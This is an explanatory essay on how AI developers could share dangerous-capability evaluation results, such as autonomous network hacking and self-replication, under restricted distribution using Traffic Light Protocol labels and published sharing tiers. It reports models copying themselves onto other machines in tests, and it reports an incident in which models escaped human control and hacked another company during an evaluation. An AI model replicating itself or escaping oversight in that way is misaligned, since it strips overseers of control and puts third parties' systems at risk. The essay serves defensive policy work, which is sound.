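# How frontier AI developers could share dangerous-capability findings under restricted distribution

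## What a dangerous-capability finding is and who might need it

A dangerous-capability finding is an evaluation result showing that an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm. The abilities that matter most to computer security are hacking and replication, where replication means that a model obtains resources and runs copies of itself without human help. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often make such findings before a model's release, when few people outside the company can check them. Rival developers, outside evaluators, governments and network defenders may all need to know about a finding, but a full account could also help attackers. One answer is restricted distribution, in which the holder of the information passes it to named recipients and limits who else may see it. Security professionals have long handled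 sensitive material this way, but it is unclear how much of their practice would suit AI test results.

One example of a dangerous-capability finding comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, imitates the IT system of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but planted none in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’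 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. These are the training and filters that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff monitoring it or responding to attacks. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. They therefore began roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold in the network would. This makes the result better evidence about what the models can do inside a network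 than about whether they can get into one from outside.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. On 17 November OpenAI published its own safety document, which rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's scale. AISI published its figures two weeks later. For about eighteen days after testing ended, only AISI, OpenAI and anyone they chose to tell could act on the test result, while everyone else had at most the rating.

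### How a capability evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a task that stands in for the harm. For hacking, evaluators first adapted capture-the-flag puzzles, security-competition exercises in which the player wins by finding a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on from these puzzles because they lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A cyber range simulates a whole network, where the model has to carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails.

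Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. If elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the test more than the model. So a success proves that the ability exists under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails may still have it. AISI accordingly describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, different prompting or a larger allowance of text to read and write.

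A model can act differently each time it is run, so evaluators repeat the run. Even if every run succeeds, a small number of runs leaves some doubt about the true success rate. The Wilson method, a standard way of putting an error range around a success rate, gives a lower bound of *n*/(*n* + 3.84) at 95% confidence when all *n* runs succeed. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower bound is about 76%.

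Evaluators can report scores in different forms, which may make them seem to disagree. Irregular, an outside evaluator, gives average success by type of task in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% in evading detection, against 51%. The two models look close on those figures, but on Zero Energy one succeeded in every completed run and the other in none, which suggests that Irregular's network tasks had become too easy to separate them. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet AISI saw the same model compromise a network built with many standard defensive practices. Both evaluators may be right, because "hardened" has no agreed measure, the targets differed, and the time and tools allowed may have differed too. Readers who see only the two headline findings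 cannot tell which of these differences explains the gap.

Developers use thresholds to turn scores into decisions. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI regards its Zero Energy runs as support for the Critical rating, particularly under the novel-attack criterion.

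### What a replication test measures

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the software that runs it. A test of this ability measures whether a model can replicate itself when instructed to, not whether it would try unprompted.

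AISI's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, split self-replication into parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, deploying them on new computers and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best-known early result, scoring above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks. The measure was lenient because it counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, and a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of doing that. RepliBench also scored the parts separately. Four stages that each succeed half the time would all succeed in about one run out of sixteen, if they were independent.

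AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report found that in the third quarter of 2025 the five best models were still doing well at the early stages of replication, obtaining computers and money, and struggling with the later ones. The institute cautioned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate. According to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

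In a May 2026 study for Palisade Research, Air and colleagues combined the stages into one test. A model had to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there, and a run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. They excluded runs in which the model refused to take part. The last column below includes those runs as failures.

| Model | Successes in runs without refusal | Rate | Rate with refusals as failures |
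|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The right rate to use depends on the question. The 33% rate is the one needed to judge what GPT-5.4 could do. The 15% rate is a better guide to present misuse of the version OpenAI serves to customers, where refusals are a real obstacle. Refusals are less reassuring for the Qwen models, which are open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them. Recipients of a message that gave only the percentage could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

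The targets in these tests were easy, each with a single weakness and no layered defences. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, so their rates measure only the skills that self-replication requires. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself. In one demonstration it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt.

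The most recent results come from Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Smaller models, of the size that might run on cheap household devices, can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Simplified tests are weak evidence of what models could do on a defended network. But one reason to doubt that models could replicate in the real world was the difficulty of breaking into new machines, and Zero Energy makes that reason weaker than it was in 2025.

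Developers' rules treat hacking and replication differently. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI has moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards. Unlike a severe hacking result, a severe replication result may not trigger a formal process inside OpenAI, which gives the company fewer occasions to tell anyone outside.

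### Who could act on a finding

Another frontier developer could use the Zero Energy result as a prompt to test its own model. By December 2026, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on the network, and no like-for-like comparison with other companies' models existed. A rival about to release a model of similar strength would have to decide whether to run a comparable test first, and whether to limit access as OpenAI did when it reserved the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users. To make those decisions, it would need to know the kind of task, the elicitation method and the score, but not the route OpenAI's model took through the network.

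Outside evaluators have to decide what to test next and how long to let a model run. They need more detail than anyone else because they have to reproduce the conditions or explain why their results differ, as AISI's and Irregular's did. AISI plans to split the next version of its range into two tests, one starting outside the network and the other from a foothold.

Defenders can act on much less information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, had advised on AISI's ranges and responded on the day of publication with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Nobody needs a record of the attack to follow that advice, but an estimate of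 how soon such capabilities will be widely available does help. AISI has found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, models that anyone can download would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns, however, that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will keep up with the latest jumps. Software vendors need more information than other defenders, because if a model finds an unknown flaw in a real product during a test, the vendor needs the exact details to fix it.

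Governments decide whether to warn the public, pay for defences or set conditions on a model's release. The British government was the evaluator for Zero Energy, so it had the result from the start, while other governments had to wait until it was published or somebody told them. The public can decide how far to trust a product and what rules to demand of its maker, so it needs to know both the conclusion and the test conditions. Some coverage presented Zero Energy as five months of human work undone in five hours, but Thesis9 pointed out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it.

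These needs differ enough that the originator (the party that first shares information and sets the limits on it) could send different versions of the finding to different recipients. How well that works depends on which parts of it are hazardous.

### Sharing, reporting and response

A finding also needs the right kind of channel. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six member firms agreed in March 2025 to share information on frontier AI risks. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, sets out three options. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments, intended for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law often requires it. Incident response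 means containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, mostly inside the affected company.

The Zero Energy result belongs under sharing because nobody suffered a break-in. The events of July 2026 were an incident because OpenAI's models escaped human control and hacked another company, as ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) recounts. But the boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest, because those models were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, according to the independent evaluator METR. The same runs could therefore yield both a capability finding and an incident to report.

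The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that firms would share less if joining a sharing group exposed them to reporting duties, and it prefers voluntary sharing for near-misses and early warning signs. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the incentive it describes is plausible. The drawback is that, unless another law or agreement requires disclosure, the developer alone decides whether to tell anyone about an alarming test result that didn't lead to an incident.

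Computer security has several arrangements for this kind of sharing. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that specify how far recipients may pass information on. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in a sector exchange security information. Some computer emergency response teams (CERTs) coordinate the disclosure of software flaws between the people who find them and the vendors.

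The idea of borrowing the ISAC model for AI goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The paper recommended importing practices from fields with more experience of dual-use research, especially computer security, and proposed that AI researchers explore "sharing regimes that favor safety and security". It covers only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or subverts an AI system, to harm someone else's security. Hacking findings fit that description well, but replication findings fit it only partly, because they also bear on what a model might do on its own, with no human attacker to keep the information from.

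## Which parts of an evaluation result are dangerous to spread

The most basic information in an evaluation result is that the capability exists. The result also includes the score, the test tasks, the elicitation method, the state of the safeguards on the version that customers use, and the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did in each run. A hacking test may also produce working exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for example to gain control of a machine.

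Different parts of an evaluation result help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that published knowledge matters most to people skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. An insight helps experts who narrowly missed it, and finished code helps people who could not have written it. By the same reasoning, knowing only that a model can hack mostly helps rival developers, while a working exploit helps even unskilled attackers.

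| Layer | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | A reason to speed up security work | A reason to seek access to the model | Proof that the level is within reach |
| Score | How urgent the threat is and what an attack costs | Which model is worth the trouble | A mark to beat |
| Test tasks | A way to judge how realistic the test was | Little, unless the tasks contain real flaws | Practice material for its own model |
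| Elicitation method | How much effort the result took | A way to get more out of any available model | Better tests and perhaps a better product |
| Transcripts | Signs of attack for monitoring tools to look for | A worked example | Training data |
| Working exploits | What a vendor needs to fix the flaw | A ready-made weapon against unpatched systems | Little beyond training data |
| State of safeguards | How far the public version is restrained | Gaps to use, if the account is specific | Ideas for its own safeguards |

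In August 2026, OpenAI shared the top layer with little else. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI gave no scores, tasks or methods, but it did describe its response, which included pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements. Attackers learned which company had a model worth stealing, though nothing about how to carry out an attack. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns that even a risk estimate can give a malicious actor a reason to seek unauthorised access.

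Spreading the test tasks mainly harms the test. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) points out that when a task reuses a known flaw, a model may succeed because it remembers the solution. Tasks that many developers hold could also end up in training data, which would make later scores less meaningful.

The risk of sharing the elicitation method is harder to judge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting more of those capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The danger is greatest with open-weight models, because an attacker can apply a new method to a copy that nobody else controls. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably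 underestimated these models slightly because it did not try to optimise their performance. A leaked method could help an attacker get the performance that AISI's testing missed. Transcripts are riskier still, because they can reveal the tasks, the elicitation method and the attack together.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published scores and a general account of the model's abilities but withheld the details of more than 99% of the software flaws the model had found, because no patch for them existed yet. Carlini and colleagues concede that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and finding a second file that gives the same string is practically impossible. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting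 the flaw to the affected party, so that anyone could recompute the string and confirm that the file had not changed. Until then, readers cannot judge from a hash whether the flaw is serious. The only evidence they had about severity was that human reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

Developers can also share safeguard results as summary figures. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government or customer can use that comparison without seeing the prompts that worked, which only the people repairing the safeguards need.

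### How a capability differs from a software flaw

AI developers have borrowed disclosure rules from computer security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, it called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term for warning the vendor of a flaw before the public. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the roughly one-month delay common for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe, who recount the episode, think AI researchers relied too readily on the analogy.

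Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. But AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to fix. This argument applies less to findings about hacking, because the targets are digital systems, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider easiest to fix at scale. However, a capable model could exploit many flaws at once, including some that no defender has found.

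A vendor can usually fix a software flaw. The developer of a closed model can respond to a dangerous capability by monitoring accounts, banning users or withdrawing the model, but this is only a partial fix and covers only that company's product. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights.

Defenders can also harden the targets. Irregular found that hardening still stopped GPT-6 Astra, but the Zero Energy result shows that stronger controls alone may not be enough. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library for transferring data. Other AI tools had reportedly already scanned the code. Defenders may therefore be able to remove most of the flaws a model can find before attackers get a similar model,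 though few projects receive as much scrutiny as curl.

A patch also gives the finder of a flaw a natural moment to publish. That moment is imperfect because, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a patch shows attackers where the flaw was while many machines still lack the fix. For a capability, the closest equivalent is when models of similar strength become widely available. AISI calls the wait for open-weight models to catch up "preparation time" for defenders. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks, but on simulated networks it matched only one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. If the difference is real, defenders have somewhat longer to prepare for long autonomous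 attacks than for isolated skills.

If a result spreads, rival developers may catch up sooner. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI found the two models to be at a similar level and regards such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer could therefore reach a dangerous level without aiming for it or hearing of a rival's result.

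Epoch AI doubts that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On an index combining about fifteen benchmarks, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some developers have stayed behind for longer. The Decoder reports that Chinese models have improved since early 2025 but have consistently trailed American ones in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Secrecy can therefore still delay others, but probably by months rather than years.

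Capabilities differ from software flaws in that a vendor's patch protects everyone who installs it, whoever found the flaw, while one developer's safeguards don't apply to a rival's model. Independent discovery alone doesn't distinguish them, because attackers often find software flaws independently too. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same research. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

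The comparison is even weaker for replication. A model that can rent computers and copy itself onto them may not be exploiting any flaw, so there may be no vendor to warn. Companies that rent out computers could check customers more carefully, but they would need to know which checks had failed.

### Three schemes for sorting findings

Three published schemes sort sensitive information about AI. One sorts it by how close a capability is to causing serious harm, another largely by whether a leak would hurt companies or national security, and the third by the type of detail.

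*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, breaks a dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, simpler skills that the full capability requires. These skills lie on a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Under the proposal, a developer would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as an internal test revealed it, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the report more strictly the closer the skill was to the red line, classifying it if necessary.

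Institutes would also alert their foreign counterparts, provided the recipient could keep the information secure. They could use a tearline, a version of an intelligence report that gives the substance but omits sources and methods. This suits hacking findings well because another government could learn how capable a model is without receiving the tasks, transcripts or exploits.

Pistillo and Stix illustrate their gradient with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the gradient would also suit replication. Developers already list obtaining resources and self-replication as steps towards autonomy. These steps do not form a strict chain, because a model could either buy computing power or break into someone else's machines, so neither skill is essential.

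Hacking ability may also progress from precursor skills to dangerous ones with little warning. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known browser flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The older model was already good at finding flaws, which would have justified a report on that precursor skill, but the ability to exploit them reliably followed within one model generation.

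Thurnherr considers what the British and American institutes should pass to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The March 2025 proposal first asks whether sharing an item would help to build trust, consensus or capacity. It then asks whether the item contains sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance capability research or harm national security. The answers lead to three groups:

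- "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default. They include evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident.
- The "Gray Area", which needs a decision in each case. It includes detailed evaluation methods, with tasks and elicitation, and the results of tests on released models.
- "High Trust" information, which the institutes should not give the whole network by default but might share with particular allies. It includes test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, and model weights.

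Under this scheme, the Zero Energy result for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been High Trust information when AISI finished testing and moved to the Gray Area when the model was released. Pistillo and Stix would have had AISI alert other institutes before the release. Thurnherr's main worry is that companies would stop cooperating if unreleased results reached their competitors. That is a serious concern while institutes depend on voluntary access, but release is a poor test of danger. A model that can replicate may pose a risk inside the developer's own systems before any customer uses it. For an open-weight model, a warning is most useful before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that some results will be far more sensitive than others.

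The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) is the scheme that most closely matches the layers of a finding. It reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies about tests of biological knowledge.

| Tier | Recipients | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, safe example tasks, main findings, limitations |
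| 2 | Trusted networks, including agencies, researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation |
| 3 | Those responsible for the model's safety, and government security bodies where appropriate | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data, private test sets |

Elicitation is in Tier 2 as a compromise. Many of the experts consulted wanted developers to publish it, but not enough agreed. The brief suggests that developers could publish the number of hours spent or general principles, such as whether the model had tools. That would suit hacking tests, where readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried but do not need their prompts.

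Tier 3 applies less well because it is based on the assumption that the weakness lies in the AI model, where the model's developer can repair it. A hacking test may instead expose a flaw in an unrelated vendor's software. The brief allows evaluators to share a model's weaknesses more widely after a fix or a set period, for example 12 months. Open-weight models have caught up so quickly that a 12-month wait would be hard to justify for a hacking score, but an unpatched flaw could remain dangerous for longer. The tiers also don't specify how recipients should mark the information and pass it on, which is what labels such as TLP are for.

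How widely a detail is shared can also depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need detail to judge whether weak elicitation explains the failure. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level, much as OpenAI did in August. Withholding exploits and elicitation methods is sensible, but withholding the rest of the finding too would give outsiders the least evidence about the most serious claims.

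Developers may commit to less than any of these schemes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's aim to inform governments when a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The company says it may share the evaluation's design, the results and any robustness tests. The review criticizes this policy because the company decides what to share and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports when it deploys a model.

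### The case for publication

Public results let outsiders correct a developer's claims. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI used public evidence to confirm the leap in exploitation, but found the case for a leap in discovery less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations using the model was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, so higher spending may explain part of the rise. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. It could make that comparison only because Anthropic had published some details.

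A government institute with access to the model can check more than the public can, and its published results may also include failures. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had not completed its simulated industrial network, but cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Without that caveat, defenders of industrial equipment could have read the failure as reassurance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar case for giving outside evaluators a developer's internal results, which help them interpret their own findings and test the company's safety claims. It accepts that this increases security risks, and suggests sharing high-level information where a company puts security first.

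Publication also reaches defenders that a restricted list would leave out. A small company is unlikely to belong to a trusted network, but it could act on the advice the NCSC published after the Zero Energy result. The case for publication is therefore strongest for two layers, the existence of a capability and a summary score with its test conditions, at least once the developer has secured the model.

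Outsiders can still demand some account of what happened in the layers that stay private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares ways of reporting outside reviews of developers. Announcing only that a review took place gives the public no basis for judging whether the developer dealt with any problems, whereas publishing the developer's planned follow-up could make it more accountable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes a public log that names the categories withheld, the committee members who approved the restriction and the date for reviewing it. Others could then challenge a restriction that was too broad or had outlasted its review date. Such a log would reveal that a hazardous finding exists, so an entry about an unreleased model might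 have to wait until the developer had secured the model.

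## Distribution labels: the Traffic Light Protocol

An originator that shares part of a finding can mark it with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). According to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, TLP began in the United Kingdom to encourage sharing between security professionals in government and industry. People could agree once on what a few colours meant instead of negotiating terms for every exchange. *ISTLP* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted an early British version for European response teams. Its rules required everyone present to sign up before anyone discussed RED information, and guests had to leave the room.

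FIRST, a global association of incident response and security teams, published a common standard for the protocol in 2016, but it did not settle what AMBER meant. Cimpanu (2022) recounts in *FIRST releases TLP v2.0* that some organisations kept AMBER documents to themselves while others passed them to customers. In August 2022, FIRST published version 2.0, which added the label AMBER+STRICT to separate the two readings and renamed WHITE to CLEAR.

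### The labels and who controls them

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the text of version 2.0, defines the labels as follows:

- TLP:RED is for individual recipients only. If someone shares it in a meeting, only the people present may know it. It suits information that nobody could act on without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT stays inside the recipient's organisation, among people who need to know.
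- TLP:AMBER may also go to the organisation's clients if they need it to protect themselves or prevent further harm.
- TLP:GREEN may go to anyone in the recipient's community, but not through channels the public can access.
- TLP:CLEAR may go to anyone.

The originator chooses the label and must make sure recipients understand it. The originator can also add its own restrictions, which recipients must follow. A recipient who wants to share more widely needs the originator's explicit permission. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes three ways to get it. The recipient can ask each time, sign a standing agreement, or have the originator add a caveat, a written note about who else may see the information.

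Recipients keep some freedom under every label. Two recipients of a document may discuss it with each other, even if it is labelled RED. An organisation may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect others without showing them the document. A cloud provider could therefore respond to a replication finding by checking its customers more carefully, without telling them why.

Sharing findings aloud requires more care than sharing them in writing. CISA advises listeners to treat unlabelled spoken information as CLEAR, so a researcher who describes a test result on a call and forgets to name a colour has in effect cleared it for public release.

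### Labelling a finding layer by layer

Suppose an invented developer, Corvid, tests an unreleased model that takes over a simulated company network in nine out of ten runs. In one run, the model also exploits a previously unknown flaw in a real remote-access product. Corvid could label the parts of this finding separately.

| Layer | Label | First recipient | Who may end up with it |
|---|---|---|---|
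| Capability exists | CLEAR | The public | Anyone |
| Score and test conditions | GREEN | Security teams at several companies | Anyone in the cybersecurity community |
| Transcripts, cut down to signs of attack | AMBER | A security company | Its staff and clients who need to know |
| Test tasks | AMBER+STRICT | A rival developer | The rival's staff who need to know |
| Elicitation method | AMBER+STRICT | A government testing institute | The institute's staff who need to know |
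| Working exploit | AMBER+STRICT | The product's vendor | The vendor's staff who need to know |
| Gaps in the model's safeguards | RED | Two researchers at the institute | Those two people |

AMBER+STRICT suits the exploit better than RED, even though the exploit is the most dangerous item. An engineer who received it as RED could not show it to the colleagues who would have to write the patch. AMBER+STRICT allows that sharing but leaves the vendor to decide which employees need to know, so Corvid could add a caveat limiting the exploit to the repair team.

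The security company can pass the cut-down transcripts to a client, such as a bank. Under CISA's guidance it should mark the bank's copy AMBER+STRICT, because Corvid authorised only the security company to share with clients. If every client could pass the file to its own clients as AMBER, the label would soon have the same effect as GREEN. But the bank may have hired a second firm to monitor its network, and under CISA's guidance the bank can't give that firm the file without Corvid's permission. The second firm might then be watching for the attack without knowing what it looks like.

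If Corvid had sent the same file to an ISAC's managers as AMBER, they could have sent it to the members, but one member could not have forwarded it to another. Under AMBER+STRICT, the managers would have needed Corvid's permission to send it to the members.

At the government institute, staff could use the elicitation method in their own tests but could not forward it to the country's cyber-defence agency. The two researchers who know about the safeguard gaps could not brief their director. They would have to ask Corvid for permission to share further, which would be slow in an emergency but would let Corvid keep track of who knows.

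The label does not stop a rival developer that receives the test tasks from training its next model on them, which would spoil the test even if the tasks never leaked.

### Where the labels fit badly

How widely a recipient can share an AMBER finding depends on who counts as its client. FIRST defines clients as people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. This is clear for a security company, but a frontier developer may have millions of customers who use one model for many purposes. A business that pays for the model to scan its code for flaws might be a client, while someone who uses it to plan a holiday presumably is not. CISA counts only stakeholders and constituents that have a legal agreement with it, but that test would exclude few of a developer's customers, since they all accept terms of service. Clients must also need to know the information, but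 the recipient decides which of them do. An originator sending a finding to another developer would do better to use AMBER+STRICT and name any exceptions.

GREEN has a similar problem with the word "community". Under FIRST's standard, recipients should assume it means the cybersecurity and defence community if the originator doesn't define it. This default is too broad for Corvid's score because it includes security practitioners everywhere, with no list of members. It also leaves out some people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour but don't work in cybersecurity. That matters most for replication findings, which also concern researchers who study whether a model might act on its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that frontier AI has no central information-sharing body, so there is no obvious membership list to use instead. Corvid would have to write its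 own list of, for example, specific companies and institutes.

No TLP label has an expiry date. A recipient must keep following an AMBER label until the originator changes it, even if the information has become harmless or the originator no longer answers messages. A model's score on a hacking test may stop being sensitive well before an unpatched flaw does. A single label cannot show that difference, so the originator has to remember to review each item.

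The labels also don't limit how recipients use the information. Version 1.0, which CERT/CC's *Traffic Light Protocol* reproduces, stated that TLP was not designed for "restrictions on action or instrumentation of information". FIRST dropped those words from version 2.0 but added no rules on use. A recipient could argue that training a model on an AMBER document keeps the information inside the organisation. But the trained model might later reproduce parts of the document for its users, or be better at the task the document describes, and the originator would have trouble proving that the document was the cause.

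A caveat can fill some of these gaps. One of CISA's sample caveats lets a recipient share information with its security provider but forbids the provider to use it for other clients, which sets a precedent for limiting use. Corvid could mark its test tasks "AMBER+STRICT, not for training, CLEAR from 1 June". But caveats like this make labels slower to write and easier to misread, and TLP became popular because people could apply it without much thought.

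Ignoring a label carries no penalty either. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) acknowledges that TLP is not legally binding. It commits US agencies to following the markings on voluntarily shared information unless the markings conflict with law or policy. CISA's guide gives the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as an example of a law that TLP does not override, because it required federal agencies to share certain threat information with one another. A developer that sends such information to one agency as AMBER+STRICT therefore can't rely on the label to keep it there.

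### How consistently people use TLP

MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat information, has a joke tag called TLP:UNCLEAR for cases in which everyone is too confused to know whether they may share something. The tag shows that practitioners are familiar with this confusion, but not how common it is.

Better evidence comes from the definitions that organisations publish. They disagree most about AMBER, and the disagreement affects who receives the information.

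| Source of the definition | May AMBER go to clients? | May AMBER go to outside security providers? |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST, version 2.0 | Yes, if they need to know | Not mentioned |
| CISA | Yes, if they need to know | Only with the originator's permission |
| FS-ISAC | No | Yes, if a contract binds them to confidentiality |
| ANSSI | Not addressed | Yes, to protect the recipient's own systems |

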